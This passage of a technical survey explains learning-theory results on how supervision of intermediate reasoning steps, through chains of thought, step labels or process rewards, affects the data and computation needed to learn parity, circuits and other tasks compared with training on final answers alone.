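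Their model is a one-layer transformer in which attention feeds into a small network of ReLU units. Each position and bit value has its own random vector, called an embedding. At the start, attention is uniform and the ReLU units ignore its output. The proof then follows training through three phases:

1. The weights that connect the ReLU units to the attention output line up with the embedding of the hidden bit for each step, because only that bit correlates with the next token.
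2. Now that the units use the attention output, the gradient also reaches the attention scores. It raises the weight on the position whose embedding the units respond to, until nearly all attention is on that position.
3. With the right bit available, the units learn how to combine it with the current token.

The first phase requires the chain. When the answer depends on more than one hidden bit, no single bit correlates with it, so the ReLU units have nothing to align with. The third phase goes beyond Kim and Suzuki's proof because this network must learn the two-bit operation instead of receiving it as a fixed function.

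Under the theorem's conditions, the model reaches perfect accuracy after a constant number of updates on small batches. The number of examples is proportional to d, apart from logarithmic factors. After training, the attention on each step's hidden bit is within 1/d⁸ of 1, so an observer could read the hidden set from the attention weights.

The matching impossibility result relies on a memory limit, unlike the gradient arguments. Wen and colleagues first show that a one-layer transformer with comparatively few parameters can represent the parity without a chain. They then limit training memory to less than about d × k bits and the number of passes over the data to a constant. Under these limits, reaching any accuracy above 50% takes a number of examples exponential in k. Gaussian elimination gets around the gradient arguments by storing about d examples, but they would not fit within this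 memory limit. The result does not assume adversarial errors in the gradients, and it also covers updates on single examples, which Abbe and Sandon's specially built networks relied on.

The proof assumes that the embeddings and output weights stay frozen and that the starting weights are designed so that different ReLU units respond to each position and value. This design lets the network separate the two cases, which makes the hidden bit visible. The theorem also assumes that k lies between d/log⁵ d and d/log⁴ d, up to a term for the chance of failure. With natural logarithms, even the upper limit is below 1 until d exceeds about 5,500, so the theorem does not apply to inputs of a few dozen bits.

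A running chain of intermediate steps helps even when there is no hidden set of bits to find. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives an error bound for the parity of all input bits, and the bound is much more favourable when the training data include those steps.

### Judging steps instead of showing them

In all these proofs, the training data contain the correct steps. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that judgements of the model's own steps can be enough to learn parity. The proof uses policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that raises the probability of sampled outputs in proportion to their reward. The model is again a one-layer transformer with attention based on position, and it follows the tree of pairwise parities. It now outputs a probability and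 uses it to sample each value as +1 or −1.

Each step receives a positive reward if it is right and an equal negative reward if it is wrong. A step counts as right if it follows correctly from the steps the model actually wrote, even if those were wrong. In the eight-bit example, a model that writes 1, 1, 0 instead of 1, 0, 1 is therefore penalized only for the second step.

With this reward, the model learns the whole chain in one update, mainly because each step has only two possible values. The reward makes a correctly sampled value more likely, and the penalty for a wrong value lowers its probability and raises that of the right value by the same amount. On average, the gradient is the same as if the supervisor had shown the model the correct continuation. The same triple products as in Kim and Suzuki's proof then make the right pair of positions stand out.

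The model can learn the later steps at the same time only because it samples its outputs. With 30 input bits, the untrained model writes +1 on the lowest level of the tree about one time in 30. If it always wrote −1, all positions on that level would look the same, and training could not identify which ones matter to the next level. The rare +1s provide a weak signal, which is enough in the theorem because the update depends only on the sign of each gradient component and the gradient is an exact average over all inputs and chains. A real training run would have to estimate that average from samples, and Lyu and colleagues leave the effects of limited data to future work.

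They compared this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained to reproduce the correct chain. Without teacher forcing, supervised fine-tuning learns one level of the tree per update, so sixteen hidden bits take four updates. The label for a second-level step is the parity of four input bits, and the model's own first-level values carry no information about that parity until they are correct. This version needs no filter or extra strings, unlike Kim and Suzuki's, but it restricts each level to values from the level directly below.

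The type of training does not determine whether a model learns the chain all at once or level by level. What matters is whether the feedback on each step fits the earlier steps that the model received:

| Training method | Earlier steps the model receives | Standard for each step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, teacher forcing | correct ones | the correct chain | all levels in one update |
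| Supervised, no teacher forcing | its own | the correct chain | one level per update |
| Policy gradient, reward for each step | its own | what follows from its own steps | all levels in one update |
| Policy gradient, reward for each step | its own | the correct chain | can become level by level |
| Policy gradient, reward for the answer only | its own | none, except for the answer | gradient contains almost no information about the hidden set |

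For the last row, Lyu and colleagues showed that the variance bound for end-to-end training also applies to the policy gradient. Writing out a chain is therefore not enough to make parity learnable if nothing evaluates the steps.

The positive result relies on a lot of built-in structure. Lyu and colleagues chose an activation function to suit the target, z² in the case of parity. They restricted attention with a hand-imposed mask, which they call "pretrained" and which is meant to represent what a model might know before fine-tuning. They also credited each step only with its own reward, whereas a standard policy gradient would include the rewards of later steps. The mask is less essential than it looks, because they obtained the same pattern for a chain that adds one bit at a time.

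A more serious limit is that every step is a single bit, so judging a step right or wrong gives the same information as labelling it. The proof does not cover steps with more than two possible values.

### Removing the chain after training

In each of these results, the trained model still writes out its steps before giving the answer. Two papers prove that a model can learn to answer without writing them out. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a simplified one-layer transformer first learns a hidden parity from complete chains. Training then continues on chains with more and more of the early steps removed, until the model gives the parity directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a transformer with log₂ k layers, one for each level of the tree. The model trains in log₂ k stages, each with a batch of slightly more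 than d² examples.

The final models perform the same task that gradient descent could not learn from inputs and answers alone, so they need the steps during training but not to compute the answer. Gülçehre and Bengio had seen the same thing in their image experiments, where a network that started with hints went on to solve the task without them.

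## Which other tasks show the gap?

The tree of pairwise parities works because each step is a simple function of two earlier values. Any polynomial-time computation can be split into steps like these, so supervising the intermediate steps makes all such computations learnable. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these computations without that supervision. This includes methods like Gaussian elimination, to which the parity bounds don't apply.

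### Any efficient computation as a chain

A Boolean circuit computes a function with a network of gates, each of which applies a simple operation such as AND or OR to input bits or to the outputs of earlier gates. For example, four gates are enough to find the majority value of three bits a, b and c:

1. a AND b
2. a OR b
3. c AND gate 2
4. gate 1 OR gate 3

On the input 1, 0, 1, the gates output 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the last output is the answer. Listing the outputs in this order gives a chain of thought in which each step uses two earlier values.

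Wies and colleagues generalized their parity theorem to every function computable in polynomial time, using the fact that such a function has a circuit with polynomially many gates for each input length. They replaced each gate that has many inputs with a tree of small gates, then ordered the gates so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Their theorem for recurrent networks covers steps that are the sign of a low-degree polynomial of a weighted sum of a few tokens, so they had to show that every small gate has this form. For a gate with inputs a and b, the sum a + 2b takes a different value (0, 1, 2 or 3) for each combination of bits, and a polynomial of degree 3 can produce any pattern of signs at these four values.

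Each additional input to a gate doubles the number of points, and the theorem's bound grows exponentially with the degree, so each gate must have few inputs. Under that condition, the network learns the whole chain in a polynomial number of updates. Training doesn't require specifying in advance which earlier values each gate uses, although whoever writes the chains needs a circuit.

### Hardness for every efficient learner

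For a separation, some of these functions must also be hard to learn from answers alone. Pseudorandom functions, which the cryptographers Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced in the 1980s, are candidates. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key no polynomial-time procedure can distinguish its outputs from random bits. If a learner could study some input-output pairs and then predict new outputs correctly 51% of the time, it would distinguish the function from a random one, because nobody can do better than 50% on truly random bits. No polynomial-time learner can therefore do noticeably better than guessing.

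Wies and colleagues combined this kind of hardness with the circuit argument and concluded that there is a yes-or-no task that a neural network learns in polynomially many updates when training includes the gate outputs. Without those outputs, every polynomial-time algorithm has an error rate above 1/2 − ε, for any constant ε. The gate outputs make the task easy because they reveal intermediate values that must stay secret for the cryptography to work. Once the key is fixed, the function is a circuit of small gates, so the learner can work out each gate separately and reproduce the function without being given the key.

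The cryptographic result is a stronger separation than the one for parity, whose hardness proofs don't rule out Gaussian elimination. It applies to any learning procedure that runs in polynomial time, including one in which a language model reasons about the examples.

The cryptographic result depends on unproven assumptions, unlike the statistical query bound for parity. If P equalled NP, a learner could quickly find a small circuit that fits the data, and such a circuit would usually predict new answers well. Proving that efficient learning is impossible here would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

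### Longer chains with simpler steps

The learner can be much simpler than a recurrent network. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that linear predictors are enough if the chains are sufficiently detailed. A linear predictor computes a weighted sum of the earlier tokens and writes 1 if the sum reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. It cannot compute the parity of two bits a and b in one step, but it can in two:

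- The first token is 1 if a + b ≥ 2.
- The second token is 1 if a + b − 2 × (first token) ≥ 1.

If both bits are 1, the first token cancels them, so the second token is 0. In general, a linear predictor with separate weights for each step can reproduce any circuit of T threshold gates in T steps, which is enough to compute every polynomial-time function. Under teacher forcing, each step is an ordinary linear classification problem, so simple algorithms can learn its weights.

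The difficulty of the original task now lies in the chain, which may be very long. Malach measures the required length with length complexity, the smallest number of steps a given kind of predictor needs to compute every function in a class. More powerful predictors need fewer steps, but each step may be harder to learn.

Parity shows the trade-off clearly. Suppose 32 of 64 input bits are hidden, and each step computes the parity of up to k earlier values:

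| Values combined per step | Steps in the chain | Candidate sets for a full-size first step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 2,016 |
| 4 | 11 | 635,376 |
| 8 | 5 | 4,426,165,368 |
| 32 | 1 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

In general, the chain shortens in proportion to k, while the computation that a statistical query learner needs grows exponentially with k.

A chain of threshold steps can compute parity in far fewer steps. It finds the number of ones among the hidden bits in binary, starting with the highest digit, and the last digit is the parity. For up to seven hidden bits, the first step checks whether the count is at least 4. The second subtracts 4 if the first digit was 1 and checks whether at least 2 remain. The third subtracts 2 if the second digit was 1 and checks whether at least 1 remains. For k hidden bits, this takes about log₂ k steps, so 32 bits need six steps, compared with 31 in the tree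 of pairs.

Each of these steps uses all the hidden bits but is still a linear classification problem. So the condition in Wies and colleagues' theorem, that each step use only a few earlier values, is sufficient but not necessary. A step can use many values if the function that combines them is easy to learn.

### One rule for every step

Malach's predictor has different weights at each step, whereas a language model uses the same weights for every token. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the same next-token generator f throughout the chain. The learner must predict the last of the T tokens that f generates, whether or not the training data include the earlier ones.

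When the training data includes the complete chain, each example provides T pairs of a string and its correct next token. The learner only has to find one rule that fits all these pairs. If it can do this in polynomial time, and the class of rules isn't too complex, it can also learn to predict the final answers in polynomial time.

For linear thresholds, the learner can use linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Suppose the rule looks at the last three bits, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and a constant b. If the string 101 is followed by 1, then w₁ + w₃ + b ≥ 0. The last three bits are now 011, and if the next token is 0, then w₂ + w₃ + b < 0. A thousand chains of 50 steps give 50,000 such inequalities, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy them all.

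Without the chain, the learner can't determine which inequalities to write down, because each one depends on earlier tokens that are hidden. A 20-step chain has 19 hidden binary tokens, so each example has 524,288 possible chains. That count doesn't prove the task is hard, since a clever algorithm might avoid searching through them.

For the proof, Joshi and colleagues assumed that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn threshold circuits of polynomial size and some fixed depth, even to a constant error rate below 50%. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The assumption would follow from any of several standard ones in cryptography, such as that inverting RSA encryption is hard or that factoring certain large integers is hard. They showed that a linear threshold applied repeatedly can imitate any such circuit. An efficient method for learning repeated linear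 thresholds from answers would therefore also learn the circuits, contradicting the assumption.

The imitation needs many weights because the weights move one position along the string at every step, so a weight meant to connect one pair of gates can end up affecting another. In the 2025 construction, the number of weights grows roughly as sᴸ for a circuit with s gates and depth L, so it is practical only for shallow circuits.

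In *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) remove the dependence on depth. They prevent the unwanted overlaps by spacing the weights according to a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which every pair has a different difference. In the set 0, 1, 4, 6, for example, the differences are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A circuit with n inputs and s gates needs on the order of ns + s² weights and s² steps. For 100 inputs, 100 gates and depth 4, that is about 20,000 weights up to a constant factor, compared with up to about 22 billion under the earlier formula.

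A single threshold neuron, applied repeatedly, can therefore carry out any polynomial-time computation and can be learned efficiently from complete chains. Because the neuron can also imitate deep circuits, the proof that answers alone are not enough to learn it efficiently now requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. This is about the weakest assumption in cryptography, since most encryption would be impossible without them.

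These results concern computing time. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) uses the same framework to study the separate question of how many examples each kind of training needs.

### How few labelled steps are enough?

In Wies and colleagues' chain for parity, the number of labelled steps is proportional to the input length. They left open whether a constant number could give a similar advantage. Malach's result reduces the number to about log₂ k, and whether fewer would work depends on what the labels contain.

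If each step's label is the parity of some of the hidden bits, a fixed number of steps isn't enough for learners that see only averages. With 32 hidden bits and three steps, at least one step has to combine 12 or more values. For any fixed number of steps, this minimum grows in proportion to the number of hidden bits.

Other labels reveal much more. Suppose each example includes an extra label that is 1 if at least half of the 32 hidden bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For any hidden bit, this label is 1 about 14 percentage points more often when the bit is 1 than when it is 0. The other input bits have no effect on it. With random inputs, a few thousand examples are enough to identify the hidden set, and a learner that knows the task is a parity can then compute the answer. A neural network would still have to learn how to combine the bits it had found, so this argument doesn't show whether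 gradient descent would learn the task.

A revealed value can also help by making the remaining problem smaller. In a task discussed in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), one revealed bit turns a parity of three bits into a parity of two. For d input bits, this reduces the number of examples needed from at least the order of d² to roughly d, which is a useful but not exponential saving.

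For hardness against every efficient algorithm, the closest answer comes from the 2026 paper by Joshi and colleagues on learning from several sources. They showed that repeated linear thresholds are hard to learn from answers even when the chains are very short. The 2025 proof needed chains about as long as the number of weights d. The new lengths depend on the assumption:

| Assumption | Chain length sufficient for hardness |
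|---|---|
| Certain lattice problems take exponential time, even on quantum computers | anything that grows faster than log d × log log d |
| Random logical formulas are hard to refute | anything that grows faster than log d |
| Certain simple pseudorandom generators exist | anything that grows without limit, however slowly |

The same tasks are learnable in polynomial time from complete chains. Under the last assumption, the number of labelled steps needed for a separation can therefore grow as slowly as we like. It is still unknown whether a constant number is enough for this class. It would be enough if learning the intersection of a constant number of half-spaces (regions on one side of a flat boundary) is hard, but whether it is hard is a long-standing open problem.

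When the full chain is long, a learner may not need labels for most of it. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for semiautomata, which update a current state by the same rule for each input symbol. Examples include keeping a running total modulo 7 and checking whether a text matches a pattern. Semiautomata are also hard to learn in general from final states alone, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Learning from complete chains requires a total number of labels proportional to the chain length T.

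The learner can request the state at any step, but each request counts against it. It splits long problems into shorter blocks, learns to predict the state at the end of a block, and chains the predictions together. If a problem has T = 10,000 steps and each block has 100, the final answer depends on 100 predictions. An error rate of 1/400 per block then guarantees that the answer is wrong at most 25% of the time.

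Learning each block that accurately would normally take enough extra labels to cancel the savings. To avoid this, the algorithm uses boosting, which trains several weak predictors, concentrates each on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and combines them by vote. One level of blocks reduces the number of labels to roughly the order of √T. With repeated splitting, the number of labels grows more slowly than any fixed power of T.

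This method works because the current state contains everything the computation needs to continue, so any part of a long problem is a complete shorter problem. It also assumes that the supervisor can provide one intermediate state without producing all the states before it. That assumption is reasonable for modular sums, where parallel computation can find a single state quickly, but less reasonable for a proof whose tenth line depends on the nine before it. Joshi and colleagues list efficient learning for general chains with missing steps as an open problem.

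### From existence proofs to natural tasks

The universality theorems show that detailed chains are enough to learn any polynomial-time function, and that some of these functions are hard to learn without them. They don't identify which natural tasks are hard to learn from answers alone. Majority and parity both have small circuits, but a linear predictor can learn majority without intermediate steps. Wies and colleagues acknowledged that it is unclear which tasks practical networks need decomposition to learn.

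The hardness results are also worst-case results. They show that no efficient algorithm succeeds on every function in a class and every distribution of inputs, but typical functions and inputs may be much easier. Joshi and colleagues note that critics often object to such results for this reason. Their own positive results rely on a similar distinction, because training a transformer is also hard in the worst case, but next-token prediction on rich and consistent chains seems to work in practice.

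Even simple learners can do well on a hard task when they are trained on detailed chains. Malach trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention mechanism to multiply two four-digit numbers, using chains that wrote out the multiplication algorithm. The network got 96.9% of the products exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4, a far larger language model from 2023. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of the chains, because GPT-4 had no special training for the task and the experiment didn't include the same network trained on products alone.

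Magen and colleagues trained a single repeated neuron on the internal activations of an image classifier, and its output matched the classifier's on about 99% of test images. The task did not require this chain of intermediate steps, since ordinary networks learn to classify such images from labels alone.

The theorems also assume that every chain is complete, correct, and short enough to be practical. But a chain of polynomial length can still be very long. A program that performs a billion operations needs a gate-level chain of roughly a billion tokens or more for every training example. Malach notes that collecting such data may be too expensive or even impossible.

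Even complete and correct chains may not be the best training data for a general-purpose model. *Reasoning Core* (2026) compared training on answers alone with training on step-by-step targets for several tasks, including parsing and finding paths in graphs. The parsing targets reproduced the operations of a standard parsing algorithm, and the graph targets followed breadth-first search or Dijkstra's algorithm, including each update to the distances. Models trained on these steps did consistently worse than those trained on answers alone. Neither matching the training budgets nor shortening the chains changed this.

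This doesn't contradict the theorems, which guarantee low error on the task that the chains demonstrate but don't cover whether learning its steps helps with other tasks. The experiment measured performance on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning problems, and how well the models predicted ordinary web text. *Reasoning Core* suggests that the more transferable skill may be recognizing the overall structure of a problem, which a model might learn better from answers than from an algorithm's detailed bookkeeping.

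## Do step labels save data or computation?

Step labels can help when data are scarce or when computing time is, and a task may have only one of these problems.

### Parity as a system of equations

If the labels contain no errors, a modest number of final answers is enough to find the hidden set of a parity. Let cᵢ be 1 if position i is in the hidden set and 0 otherwise. The answer for an input is the sum of the cᵢ at the positions where the input has a 1, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the inputs have four bits and the training data are:

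| Input | Answer | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | c₁ + c₂ = 1 |
| 0111 | 0 | c₂ + c₃ + c₄ = 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | c₁ + c₃ = 0 |
| 0011 | 1 | c₃ + c₄ = 1 |

Adding the equations for 0111 and 0011 cancels c₃ and c₄ and leaves c₂ = 1. The equation for 1100 then gives c₁ = 0, the one for 1010 gives c₃ = 0, and the one for 0011 gives c₄ = 1. The hidden set is positions 2 and 4.

Gaussian elimination carries out these cancellations systematically. Four bits have 16 possible hidden sets, and each new equation halves the number that remain, to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. An equation that follows from earlier ones adds nothing, so a few spare examples are useful. The chance that d + 1 random examples are enough is only about 58%, though *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) describes it as high. With d + 10 examples, the chance is 99.9%.

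For 1,000 input bits, that means 1,010 examples and at most about a billion simple operations. No method could work with many fewer examples, because each example's answer is a single bit. There are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to choose 500 positions out of 1,000, so identifying the right one takes at least 995 bits.

The difficulty for gradient descent is therefore computational. Reyzin lists elimination, hashing and bucketing among the few known techniques that have no equivalent for learners that use only averages. Step labels let such learners find a hidden set that the answers alone already determine.

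Step labels also reduce the number of examples needed. With 500 hidden bits out of 1,000, the tree of pairwise parities has 499 steps and about 394 million candidate pairs across all of them. A wrong pair matches a step's labels on n examples by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so after 39 examples there is less than a 0.1% chance that any wrong pair remains. Without step labels, 1,010 examples are needed, although the 39 examples have 499 labels each, or 19,461 in total. Checking the pairs takes hundreds of millions of comparisons, which isn't much faster than elimination, so step labels save little time for an algorithm that can solve equations.

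Elimination also needs memory. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that any algorithm with less than d²/25 bits of memory needs an exponential number of examples to learn parity over d input bits from answers. For 1,000 input bits the threshold is 40,000 bits of memory, and elimination stores about a million. A learner with memory below the threshold would need far more data than the 1,010 answers that determine the hidden set.

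### What noise changes

If each answer has a 25% chance of being wrong, adding two answers, as in the four-bit example, gives a wrong result 37.5% of the time. In general, the sum of s answers is wrong with probability 1/2 − (1/2)^(s+1), as *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* explains. For 15 answers this is 49.998%, so elimination soon produces equations that are right barely more often than chance.

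Even with noise, about 10,100 examples are enough to tell the true hidden set apart from every other subset of 1,000 positions. This follows from a standard probability bound, because the true set agrees with 75% of the noisy answers on average and any other set agrees with 50%. That is only about ten times as many examples as without noise, but the obvious way to use them is to test all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. The algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman is faster, but its running time of 2^O(d/log d) is still far from polynomial.

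*On the Hardness of PAC-learning Stabilizer States with Noise* (2021) compares the jump in difficulty to a phase transition. Reyzin reports that noisy parity is widely believed to have no efficient algorithm, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still uses it as a central benchmark for hardness.

Noisy step labels cause much less trouble, provided that their errors are independent. To test a candidate pair, a learner adds at most three labels, the step's own and those of the two earlier values. The right pair therefore matches at least 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a wrong one, and the learner can detect this difference by averaging over a moderate number of examples. With noise, step labels thus save computation even compared with the best known algorithms.

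### How data needs grow with the length of the chain

Parity is a single task whose chain has a fixed form. To compare data needs more generally, learning theorists use the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. For example, linear thresholds on d bits have VC dimension d + 1. For ordinary yes-or-no tasks, the number of examples needed is proportional to the VC dimension divided by the error rate ε, plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample.

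Joshi and colleagues applied this to chains in which one next-token generator produces all T tokens. If the generator comes from a class of VC dimension D, learning from answers alone requires at most on the order of D × T examples. Some classes need that many. For these classes, with fewer than DT/2 examples, any learner has some target on which, with probability 0.8, its error is at least 25%. Learning from complete chains requires only on the order of D × log T examples.

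The difference comes from the number of strings, N, on which the candidate rules might disagree. A class of VC dimension D can label N strings in at most about N^D ways, and the data needed grows with the logarithm of that number, D log N. If the learner sees m complete chains of T steps, N is mT, the number of strings to which the generator was applied. If it sees only the answers, each input could have continued in up to 2ᵀ ways, so N is about m × 2ᵀ. Log N therefore grows like log T with complete chains and like T with answers alone.

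Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran removed the remaining log T in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. Their Theorem 2.1 states that for any class of finite VC dimension, the number of chains needed is at most

(c/ε) × (log 1/ε + log 1/δ)

where c depends on the class but not on T. The proof builds a rule from a vote among several candidates, each determined by a small number of training chains. The whole rule can then be reconstructed from a few chains, however long they are, and a rule that depends on so few examples but fits all the others is unlikely to do badly on new inputs.

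Their Theorem 2.2 shows that when the learner sees only the answers after T steps, the VC dimension can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear. For any function r(T) that never decreases and satisfies r(T₁ + T₂) ≤ r(T₁) + r(T₂), such as √T rounded up, some class of generators has a VC dimension between r(T) and 2r(T) in this setting. The length of a chain therefore doesn't determine how much more data the learner needs when the steps are missing.

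One of their examples shows a saving in data without a saving in computation. Each generator has a hidden infinite sequence of bits. If the string so far is the beginning of that sequence, the generator writes the next bit, and otherwise it writes 0. Suppose the generator writes T = 100 bits, the hidden sequence starts with 100 zeros, and the inputs are strings of 1 to 100 zeros. The answer for an input of i zeros is then bit 100 + i of the sequence. Each answer reveals one of the 100 unknown bits and nothing about the others, so a learner that sees only answers needs most of the inputs. A single chain that starts from 100 zeros reveals all 100 bits. The chain doesn't save computation, because a learner with only the answers just has to store them in a table.

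Such large savings require a class with a great many rules. If the class is finite, Joshi and colleagues' bound is

(2/ε) × (log |F| + log 1/δ)

where |F| is the number of rules. It holds for answers as well as chains, and T doesn't appear in it. A neural network with P parameters stored in 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16P) rules, so if one of them is correct, the number of answers needed is at most of the order of P/ε. Finding that rule may take far too long, but extending the chain from a hundred steps to a million does not raise this limit on the data.

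The comparison also changes if every step has its own rule, as in Malach's model. There are then T rules to learn, and the data needed grows linearly with T even when the chains are visible:

| What the learner knows about the generator | Examples needed from answers | Examples needed from chains |
|---|---|---|
| one of finitely many rules, reused at each step | order log \|F\| | order log \|F\| |
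| one rule from a class of VC dimension D, reused at each step | between constant and order D × T, depending on the class | independent of T |
| a separate rule for each step | can grow linearly with T | can grow linearly with T |

For repeated linear thresholds with d weights, Hanneke and colleagues' method needs on the order of d/ε chains. For learning from answers alone, Joshi and colleagues' bound is on the order of d²/ε answers when the chains are long, but they did not know whether that many were necessary. They and Magen and colleagues both say that the main benefit of chains for this class is computational.

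### How much a chain reveals

These bounds describe how data needs change with T, but they don't measure how informative a particular kind of chain is. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) proposed such a measure in *CoT Information*. They define the chain-of-thought information between two rules as the negative logarithm of the probability that both produce the same chain and the same answer on a random input. For a given target rule and error rate ε, the information I is the smallest value between the target and any rule whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs.

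A rule at distance I from the target matches all of m training chains with probability e^(−mI). To exclude every bad rule in a finite class H with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = (log |H| + log 1/δ) / I

With answers alone, ε replaces I in the formula. Suppose there are a million rules, and δ and the target error rate ε are both 1%. The formula for answers then gives about 1,840 examples. If every bad rule differs from the target somewhere in the chain or answer on at least half of the inputs, I is at least log 2, or about 0.69, and 27 chains are enough. This is possible because a rule that rarely gives a wrong answer may still often produce different steps from the target.

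I is never smaller than ε, so correct chains can't increase the amount of data needed as long as some rule in the class reproduces them. Chains unrelated to the answers don't reduce it either. A chain that writes out the whole rule makes I infinite, and one example is enough. Altabaa and colleagues also proved that with fewer than log(1/δ)/I chains, the probability is at least δ that some rule with error ε or more fits all the learner's data.

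The measure was tested on finite automata. The answer is whether the automaton ends in a particular state after reading a string, and the chain is the sequence of states it visits. For strings of 10 symbols, the measure predicted that chains would reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600. In simulations, the factor was between 100 and 1,000. Most of the information was in the early part of the chain, so adding later states helped less and less.

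The saving was much smaller for a repeated linear threshold with eight weights, each −1, 0 or 1, over 16 steps. The measure predicted a factor of 6, and the simulations gave about 5. In both experiments the learner found every rule that fit the data and picked one at random. This works for the 6,561 rules in the threshold class but would take far too long for a large class. The simulations therefore measure the saving in data and provide no evidence about computing time.

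For parity, the measure shows no saving. If a candidate set replaces one hidden position with a neighbouring one, the answer changes on half of the inputs, and any step that changes does so on the same half. The information is therefore log 2 with or without the chain, even though 39 chains can replace 1,010 answers in the 1,000-bit example. The formula does not capture this saving because it treats every wrong set as if it were as hard to exclude as the hardest one, while most wrong sets differ from the true set at many steps.

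### Chains with random steps

Language models usually sample their tokens, so the same prompt can produce different chains. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) extended the theory to generators that give a probability for each next token. The learner has to predict the probability that the last of T binary tokens is 1. Its error ε is the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

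At a confidence of two thirds, they proved that

answers needed at error ε ≤ (40T/ε) × (1 + chains needed at error ε/24)

If ε is 0.1, T is 20, and a learner needs 100 chains at the stricter error, then 808,000 answers are enough. The stricter error is necessary in general, because Doron-Arad and colleagues built classes for which no such bound holds when both learners have the same error target. The factor T/ε is also necessary for some classes, up to a constant factor.

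The proof shows why a bound on data can coexist with a huge gap in computation. The learner takes 100 prompts whose chains are missing, 2,000 bits in total, and writes down all 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of chains. It runs the chain-based learning method on each set, and one of these runs uses the chains that actually occurred. The learner then uses further answers to combine the resulting predictors into a good one. The number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictors, and that logarithm is about 2,000, while the computation grows with the number of predictors itself.

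For one natural class of models, step labels save both data and computation. In this class, the probability of the next token is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the last d tokens. When chains have d² steps, learning takes on the order of d/ε full chains or d²/ε final answers, up to logarithmic factors. A polynomial-time algorithm can learn from the full chains, but if learning parity with noise is hard, none can learn from the final answers alone, even when the chains that produce them have at most d steps.

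The argument for d² also settles the question Joshi and colleagues left open. It uses a set of about d² prompts to which repeated linear thresholds can assign every combination of answers. Learning from answers alone therefore needs about d²/ε examples in their setting too, when the chains are at least d² steps long.

### When total rewards are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision, where the polynomial is in the number of steps T. This seems to conflict with the exponential gaps.

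The setting is offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner works from a fixed collection of recorded attempts, each listing the states reached and the action taken in each state. With process supervision the data also include a reward for each action, while with outcome supervision they include only the total reward for each attempt. The method fits a reward function so that its values, summed over each attempt, match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards, and passes the data to any algorithm designed for process supervision.

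To estimate the value of a policy (a way of choosing actions) to within ε, this takes at most on the order of

T³ × C × log(|R|/δ) / ε²

attempts. R is the set of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the recorded attempts do.

Totals are surprisingly enough, even though an estimate that is too high at one step and too low at another can still give the right total. When many attempts pass through the same state, they arrive and leave by different routes. The error on each route in would have to cancel the error on every route out, which is only possible if the errors on all the routes in are nearly the same. Jia and colleagues used this argument at every step to show that the errors in the total stay small for the new policy too.

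The result relies on several assumptions:

- The learner sees the steps and lacks only their rewards, whereas in end-to-end supervision the steps are hidden too.
- The total is the sum of the step rewards, and R contains the true reward function.
- The recorded attempts cover the states and actions that matter.
- The learner can find the best-fitting function in R, however long that takes.

The last assumption resolves the apparent conflict. Suppose the attempts are chains for a parity problem, with a total reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. R then contains one reward function for each possible hidden set. For 15 hidden bits out of 30, log |R| is only about 19, so R adds little to the data needed. But finding the best-fitting function means finding the hidden set, which takes as much computation as finding it from final answers alone.

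Jia and colleagues suggest that any performance gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from limitations of the algorithms. That is consistent with the hardness results, but a better algorithm may not close the gap. For tasks based on cryptography, no polynomial-time algorithm can close it if the usual assumptions hold.

Coverage is also a problem for language models. When each token is an action, the state is the whole text so far, so once two chains differ, they never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes a ratio between the probabilities of complete chains. If a model guesses each of 127 binary steps at random, it writes a given correct chain with probability 2⁻¹²⁷, so C is about 1.7 × 10³⁸ for a policy that always writes that chain. A value this large makes their guarantee useless in practice, though the general guarantees for process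 supervision have the same problem.

They also studied a way to obtain step rewards from outcomes. A learner can stop after a step, complete the attempt several times with some fixed policy, and measure how much that step raised the average final reward. They called this increase the step's advantage and proved that rewarding it leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome. For parity, though, if the fixed policy completes the chain by guessing, the answer is right half the time whatever the earlier steps were. Every step before the last then has an advantage of zero, so the learner still has only the final answer to learn from.

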